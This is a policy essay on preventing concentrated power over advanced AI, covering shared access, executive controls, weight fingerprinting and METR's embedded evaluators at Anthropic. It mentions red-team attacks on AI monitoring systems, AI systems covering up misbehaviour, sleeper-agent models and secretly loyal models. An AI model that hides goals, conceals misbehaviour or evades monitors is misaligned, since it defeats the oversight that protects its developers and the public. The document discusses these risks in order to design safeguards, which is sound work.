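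The obvious remedy is to give the legislature, the courts and independent auditors access on the same day. Forethought's original report recommends including representatives of all major parties. Equal access would achieve little if a ministry had hundreds of specialists and a parliamentary committee had two, so Forethought also recommends training for legislators and judges, tools designed for their work, and fellowships to bring in technical experts. Giving more people access increases the risk of leaks, which is a good reason to vet the staff. It is a weak reason to exclude the legislature, because legislators need accounts, not model weights, and many parliaments already have committees that handle state secrets.

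### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries have traded restraint for access before. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that have the technology agree to share it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb.

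An AI version would let countries use the strongest models if they agreed not to steal the weights or build dangerous models of their own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a self-described work in progress, similarly argues that if one project seems likely to dominate the world, countries outside it should receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, they might steal its weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack it. Forethought would still be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project.

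The comparison with nuclear fuel fails in several ways, most importantly because most reactor fuel can't be used directly in a bomb. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. A country with the fuel still has to enrich it, which takes a large plant that inspectors can look for. The same model weights, however, can help a chemist make medicines or poisons, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards against harmful use. Peaceful access to a dangerous model would therefore have to mean an account or a well-guarded copy.

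Uranium is also easier to track than model weights. Inspectors can weigh it and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place.

A promise of access to a service is less secure than a delivery of fuel. A power station can run for a year or more on the fuel it has, whereas the US order of June 2026 ended access to two models in one evening. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep control of the machines that run the models. The guarantee would have to come from the American or Chinese government, because a company cannot promise a service that its government may forbid. A country asked to give up its own models in exchange would be wise to insist on a local copy as well, though that copy would bring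 back the risk of theft.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done more to limit the number of nuclear powers than to reduce the power of the five that existed in 1970, all of which still have their weapons. A similar agreement on AI might prevent proliferation but leave two countries with a permanent advantage. Because it would be an agreement between states, it would not protect citizens whose own government or leading company misused a model.

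### A publicly supported research commons

Konwinski's main complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* is that a developer can limit the access it grants. He describes an Anthropic policy under which its product might silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

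His alternative is a research commons, a shared institution where scientists from universities, companies and public bodies could work on the most advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. It would need very large computing resources, access to the best models, talented researchers and staff to run it. Governments and philanthropists would fund it, and companies would also contribute. He compares it to the early internet, which grew on open protocols that no company owned.

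That comparison is only partly convincing. Anyone could adopt an internet protocol at little cost, but Konwinski puts the full cost of a new leading model in the billions of dollars. He accepts that the commons will have less money than the largest companies, and hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that those companies overlook. This may happen, but the public would still lack a model equal to the strongest private one, and a developer with exclusive access to a dangerous ability would keep that exclusive access.

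The commons could do more as a recipient of shared access. Most legislatures, hospitals and small countries don't have the specialists to test a leading model or recognise when they have been given a weaker one. A well-funded institution could do both for them, and its researchers could practise on open models before examining a secured one. Because their jobs would not depend on a developer, they could also publish unwelcome results more freely, as long as publication was safe.

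Konwinski believes that openness makes technology safer because more people can find and correct mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. The argument is strong for faults that engineers can repair after someone reports them, but weaker for a model that could help make a biological weapon, since nobody can undo its publication. If the commons trained such a model, it would have to guard the weights and decide who could use them, as a company does now.

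A commons might hesitate to criticise the government if it depended on one ministry for funding, or AI companies if it relied on them for free computing power. Konwinski's mixture of public, philanthropic and corporate money would reduce this risk if the institution could survive losing any one source. California's planned CalCompute cluster could provide some of the computing power, though not the secured models.

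## Checks on the people who control a secured model

Anyone who uses a secured model, including a research commons, depends on the developer to run the model it promised. The developer's leaders could secretly use a stronger version, or one without guardrails. Ordinary weight security does little to prevent this because it is meant to stop unauthorized access, and the leaders already have access. Restraining them requires controls that also apply to them, and outsiders who can find out when those controls fail.

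### Security against outsiders and against leaders

Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives". It should stop anyone from giving a model a secret loyalty or accessing guardrail-free models without authorisation.

A leader who wanted to misuse a secured model would have to use a version without guardrails, alter the weights, or take a copy to computers the company does not monitor. If each of these required several people's approval, the leader would still need willing colleagues, even after AI had replaced most of the staff.

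These controls work against one person or a small faction. They don't stop a united leadership from lawfully making its company very powerful, and they are little help against a government that orders the company to hand over its weights. They should therefore reduce the risk of a coup by an executive much more than they reduce the economic power of AI companies.

### Approval, separation and records

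The simplest control is to require several people to approve any access to the weights or to a model without guardrails. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request. If they decide independently, a leader who needs three approvals has a one in a thousand chance of getting them. But if the leader chose all three and can dismiss them, they will tend to agree or refuse together, and the chance may be close to 10%. At least one approver should therefore be someone the leader cannot dismiss.

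Under the controls Anthropic planned in 2024, an employee who wants access to the weights has to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get another employee's approval. This is a good defence against a rogue engineer but a weaker one against a chief executive, because the employee who has to approve the request works for the chief executive.

Separation of duties means nobody can both carry out a sensitive operation and hide it. The engineer who retrains a model should not run the tests that would reveal what changed, and the administrator who can delete records should not report to the people whose actions those records cover. This may be difficult for a small company, where few people may understand the systems well enough to do any of these jobs.

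Some staff need models without guardrails for legitimate work, such as finding out what a thief could do with a stolen model. A company can allow this and log each session, recording who opened it, who approved it, the stated purpose, and every question and answer. An executive who got access to test the model's hacking ability but used it to plan how to discredit a judge would then leave evidence. The company should send a copy of the log to someone outside the chain of command as the session happens, because a log does little to deter a leader who can delete the only copy.

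People cannot read the logs of millions of sessions, so companies use AI to monitor them. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The exercises concerned misbehaving AI, not executives, but an executive with a capable model might find similar gaps. METR also warns that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants companies to treat monitoring tools as critical to security.

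AI workers could also act as a check. Forethought describes a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want it to have ethical limits, but managers object that this would reduce productivity. Without those limits, the AI will obey an order to insert a secret loyalty into its successor if no law forbids it, whereas a human engineer might have refused or told a journalist. Forethought wants developers to train research models to refuse such orders and to refuse to help anyone get around security. This works only if leaders cannot switch to a model without guardrails, so it depends on the approvals and logs.

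### Fingerprints of the weights

A company can detect changes to a model by storing a fingerprint of its weights. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from the file. If someone changes a single weight, the string comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same fingerprint as the original. An auditor can compare the fingerprint the company recorded after its safety tests with that of the file it uses today. If the board, an auditor and a regulator each keep a copy, a leader cannot quietly replace the record.

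A match shows that the stored file is intact but does not prove that the company is running it. Anthropic's method of tracing answers to a particular set of weights addresses this gap. *Previous goals* presents the method as a defence against very sophisticated attackers, but the method could also catch an executive who altered a model, provided the executive could not also change the list of approved weights.

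Neither check covers everything that shapes a model's behaviour. Developers also give their models standing instructions and add filters, so a leader could make a model favour one politician by editing the instructions, without changing the weights. The company would have to fingerprint the instructions and filters too.

A more serious limitation is that a fingerprint reveals only changes made after someone recorded it. Forethought imagines a chief executive who orders an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation then trains a loyal successor, until the armed forces buy a system descended from them. Each finished model would match its fingerprint. Testing the finished model might not expose the loyalty either, since researchers have built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they have a chance to act. Forethought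 therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well.

Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. It used to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the check had found nothing that its other reviews had missed, so it no longer does the check routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. These results are reassuring about ordinary mistakes but much less so about sabotage, because Anthropic designed the check to find inconsistencies that Claude could detect, and a secretly loyal Claude might not report them.

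A sample can also miss a small amount of tampered data. If one training example in 100,000 carries the hidden loyalty and a reviewer reads 10,000 examples chosen at random, the reviewer has about a 10% chance of seeing a tampered one. A complete record of which data and code produced each model would help more, because investigators could consult it when they had a specific suspicion.

### Senior insiders in Anthropic's standards

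Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, the people best placed to abuse a model, from ASL-3 in 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has permanent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not on skill or rank, so the exclusion probably covers most of the people who could give a chief executive a private copy of the model.

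Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025, narrowing the standard just before having to meet it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows that the company first applied ASL-3 that same month, to Claude Opus 4. Companies such as Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. An online discussion of the change pointed out that if this makes their chief executives insiders with authorised access, ASL-3 would not require Anthropic to stop the head of a competing AI developer from copying the weights.

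Anthropic recommends controls on chief executives but does not commit to adopting them. Its most relevant plan is for a central log of AI development work, which it aims to have by 1 January 2027. The plan does not exempt executives, but it also does not give anyone outside the company's management custody of the records, so an executive might be able to interfere with them.

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will publish noteworthy findings from this monitoring in its Risk Reports, and at least one disinterested outside expert will review them. An honest report would make it hard for a leader to hide a serious incident for long. But the reports come out every three to six months, and a leader might achieve their aims before the next one.

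### Whether leaders could switch the controls off

Executives approve the security budget, appoint the people who run the systems and can usually change the rules. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader trying to seize power could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It still expects the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially, partly because a leader acting alone could not remove all of them. A company's chief executive cannot abolish government oversight, for example. If a contract's limits on how a government may use a model are built into the software, an official cannot waive them with a phone call.

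Other safeguards are easier to remove, but a leader would have to justify removing them. Forethought thinks this would be harder if the safeguard imposes little burden and staff understand its purpose. A log that slows every researcher down, for example, gives a chief executive a good excuse to scrap it. Forethought also argues that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so if a control removes that opportunity, they may never make a determined attempt to disable it.

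A control that a leader can remove only slowly and openly is worth having, even if it is not permanent. Suppose a chief executive can stop the logging of guardrail-free sessions with a message to the head of security. Misuse could begin within the hour, and perhaps only two people would know that logging had stopped. If stopping the logs instead requires a board vote and automatically alerts an outside evaluator, the executive may still win the vote, but other people will know before any misuse starts.

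Anthropic's policy has some of this friction. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic used this procedure five times between February and July 2026, including for the rewrite that turned SL4 into a recommendation, so the procedure makes changes visible but not rare. It also applies only to changes in the written policy, and a leader could ignore the policy without changing it. The outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures happens only about once a year.

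The blogger thezvi makes a related objection to the policy's demand for strong arguments that a model is safe: "They decide what is a good argument." The same objection applies to controls on leaders if the company alone judges whether those controls are adequate. If an evaluator can publish a contrary judgement, the company still makes the decision but has more to lose from a bad one.

Leaders may also accept limits out of self-interest. Forethought argues that even the most powerful people should want strong protection against coups as long as they do not know who would end up in control. The head of a company that is slightly ahead today could be at the mercy of a competitor or a president in two years. This argument is persuasive while several companies are close together, but not to a leader who expects to win. Companies are therefore more likely to agree on controls before one of them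 gains a long lead.

### What outsiders need to know

Internal controls can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. Forethought therefore also recommends that developers report what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and that governments get better at checking. The table matches each kind of outside check with the danger it addresses best. The judgements about each check's main weakness are not Forethought's.

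| Check | Danger it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal models | Leaders gain abilities that nobody else knows exist | A company can leave a model out or understate its abilities |
| Accounts of who uses how much computing power | A private project, such as secret training or weapons design | Small projects are hard to see |
| Deep access for auditors | Secret loyalties and controls that exist only on paper | Auditors may lack time, skill or independence |
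| Reports to legislators from several parties | A company and a president act together | Legislators may not understand the reports |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Insiders know about abuse but are afraid to report it | Few witnesses remain if AI does most of the work |

Records of how a developer's chips are used can help expose large secret projects, because those projects need many chips. Suppose a developer has a million chips and can explain what 95% of them are doing. The other 50,000 may be broken or idle, but they could also be running 6,250 copies of the model on a private project, if each copy needs eight chips. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so an auditor with the electricity readings could tell the difference. This method would work well for detecting a secret training run. It would probably miss a leader who used a few copies for political advice, which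 the logs of guardrail-free use are more likely to reveal.

Reports to legislators matter most when the government is part of the danger. A president can order officials to keep a powerful new ability secret, but cannot give that order to senior members of a rival party, who would have a strong political reason to object to abuse.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and gives the board a summary of all reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

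If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive, the case that matters most for a seizure of power. These rules are also only the company's own promises, and an employee who expects its leaders to break the rules has reason to doubt they would keep them. Legal protection would be more dependable, especially if it covered reports to legislators as well as managers.

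### METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The company put this into practice on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

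Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then publicly describe the removal and dispute whether it was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. This is a considerable improvement on an ordinary confidentiality agreement, under which readers might never learn that anything was missing.

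The evaluators may not examine customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture probably matters least here, because a secret loyalty comes from how a company trains a model, not from its architecture. The restriction on customer data could matter more, because if an executive gave a political ally an unfiltered account, the ally's conversations might count as customer data. An executive could also discuss a doubtful project mainly through lawyers, which might make those discussions privileged. The evaluators should at least be able to see who has an unfiltered account and who approved it.

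METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest. It reviews only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

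According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Expertise includes noticing when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to have the right values. The evaluator needs access to the finished model, and also to how the company trained it and how its safeguards work. An auditor would have to examine the same things to find a secret loyalty.

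It is harder for evaluators to be independent when the companies they evaluate choose them. CNA cites Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there from reviewing its Risk Reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These rules make it harder for the chief executive to pick a friendly reviewer, though it would be better if an outside body assigned reviewers.

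Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell is commenting from outside, but the scale of the work supports his objection. The 18,000 security issues Anthropic says it has fixed would alone come to 3,000 per evaluator.

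Bank examiners also have legal powers. A bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. METR's most valuable warning might therefore be an announcement that its access had ended or shrunk. For the same reason, a developer should have to tell the public promptly when it restricts an evaluator.

Working inside the company should still make METR harder to mislead. The reviewers of an Anthropic risk report in 2025 acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. An evaluator who can talk to engineers and read internal records is more likely to notice when the official account leaves something out.

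### Pledges, an accord and state law

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI has also promised to bring in outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks, in work published a week after Anthropic's announcement. The test gave them a close look at one set of defences, which was useful but far narrower than a permanent team with access to the company's internal systems.

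On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The committee could be a good recipient for logs and reports about executives, if its members are independent of those executives. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies made it with the White House, and a president who wanted a company's help to stay in power could not be relied on to hold that company to it.

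Illinois has an audit law, and a company cannot cancel a legally required audit the way it can withdraw an invitation to METR. How much such a law constrains a company's leaders depends on what auditors must examine. If auditors just have to confirm that a company follows its published safety framework, they will check for controls on executives only if the framework includes them.

The definitions in these laws are also a poor fit for this danger. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal from June, defines catastrophic risk by significant death, injury or damage, in line with California's SB 53. A leader could use a model to take control of a country's institutions without meeting that definition until it was too late. The proposal also counts the malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, which could cover a secret loyalty, but only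 if the modification is "unauthorized". A chief executive who can authorise changes could argue that the rule did not apply.

None of these arrangements requires evaluators to examine power concentration. METR's arrangement comes closest, because it lets METR write about Anthropic's practices in general. Its October and November reviews of the company's August risk report covered misaligned AI and automated research. Automated research is relevant because it could give one company a very long lead, but reviewers can assess that danger without examining whether the chief executive can get around the controls. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. That proposal could easily include a requirement to test the controls on senior leaders.

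### Whether inspectors would leak secrets

Every inspector is another person whom a spy could bribe, blackmail or deceive. Even organisations that take security seriously have incidents. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but a small non-profit that kept documents from several AI companies on its own computers would be an attractive target.

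That is a good reason for inspectors to work on the developer's premises and computers, as the METR team at Anthropic does. They would be subject to the same logs, device checks and limits on copying as employees. Inspectors also do not need the weights, since someone else can compute a fingerprint while they watch. A compromised inspector might still reveal what a model can do or describe a weakness in the company's defences, but this would do much less harm than the theft of the model.

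The added risk also looks small because many people already know the secrets. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so six evaluators would increase the number of readers by at most 3%. However, the evaluators may be more attractive to spies than the average employee because they see many parts of the company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes measures for protecting the information METR itself holds, including automatic escalation of security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours and at least one security audit a year.

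Inspectors who work on site are less independent, because the company controls their computers and can see which files they open. An executive with something to hide would know when they were getting close to it. Inspectors therefore need a private way to talk to staff and to reach the board or a regulator. The company could check outgoing messages for secrets without letting the executives under investigation read them, for example by having the board's own lawyers do the checking.

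### Keeping track of every copy

All of these checks are much more useful if the inspectors know where the weights are. An auditor can study the logs of every official data centre and still miss a copy that a leader keeps elsewhere. Accounts of computing power can miss it too, because they cover only the chips the auditor knows about. Strict weight security makes the company's leaders easier to oversee, because measures that stop a thief from removing the weights, such as a cap on outgoing data, also make it harder for an executive to set up a private copy.

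Suppose a developer keeps its strongest model in three locations. Inspectors could compare the fingerprints of the weights at each location, check who had entered, and see whether the electricity used matched the reported work. They could not do this if dozens of teams kept copies on unlisted machines or if someone had stolen the weights, because a developer that doesn't know where its weights are can't reliably report who is using them.

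Today's commercial models are far from this. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the regions where Claude is available that its weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The post says Anthropic probably doesn't have access to the data centres' cameras or to tamper-proof records of who enters. The inference is indirect, but if it is right, even Anthropic would struggle to prove that nobody had made an extra copy of the weights.

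An auditor could check a hundred sites in much the same way as three if the developer registered each one, ran the weights only on protected hardware and collected signed reports from every machine. That technology is not yet mature. For now, a model is easier to track on a few isolated networks, such as the restricted clusters that Anthropic has set up for its most sensitive work. The models kept on such networks are also the ones that give leaders the most power.

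Only people with access to an isolated network can oversee a model kept on it. If a developer moves its strongest model onto such a network and admits no outsiders, they will know less about the model than they did when customers could use it. The rules that let a company isolate a model should therefore also give inspectors a right of access from the first day staff use the model.
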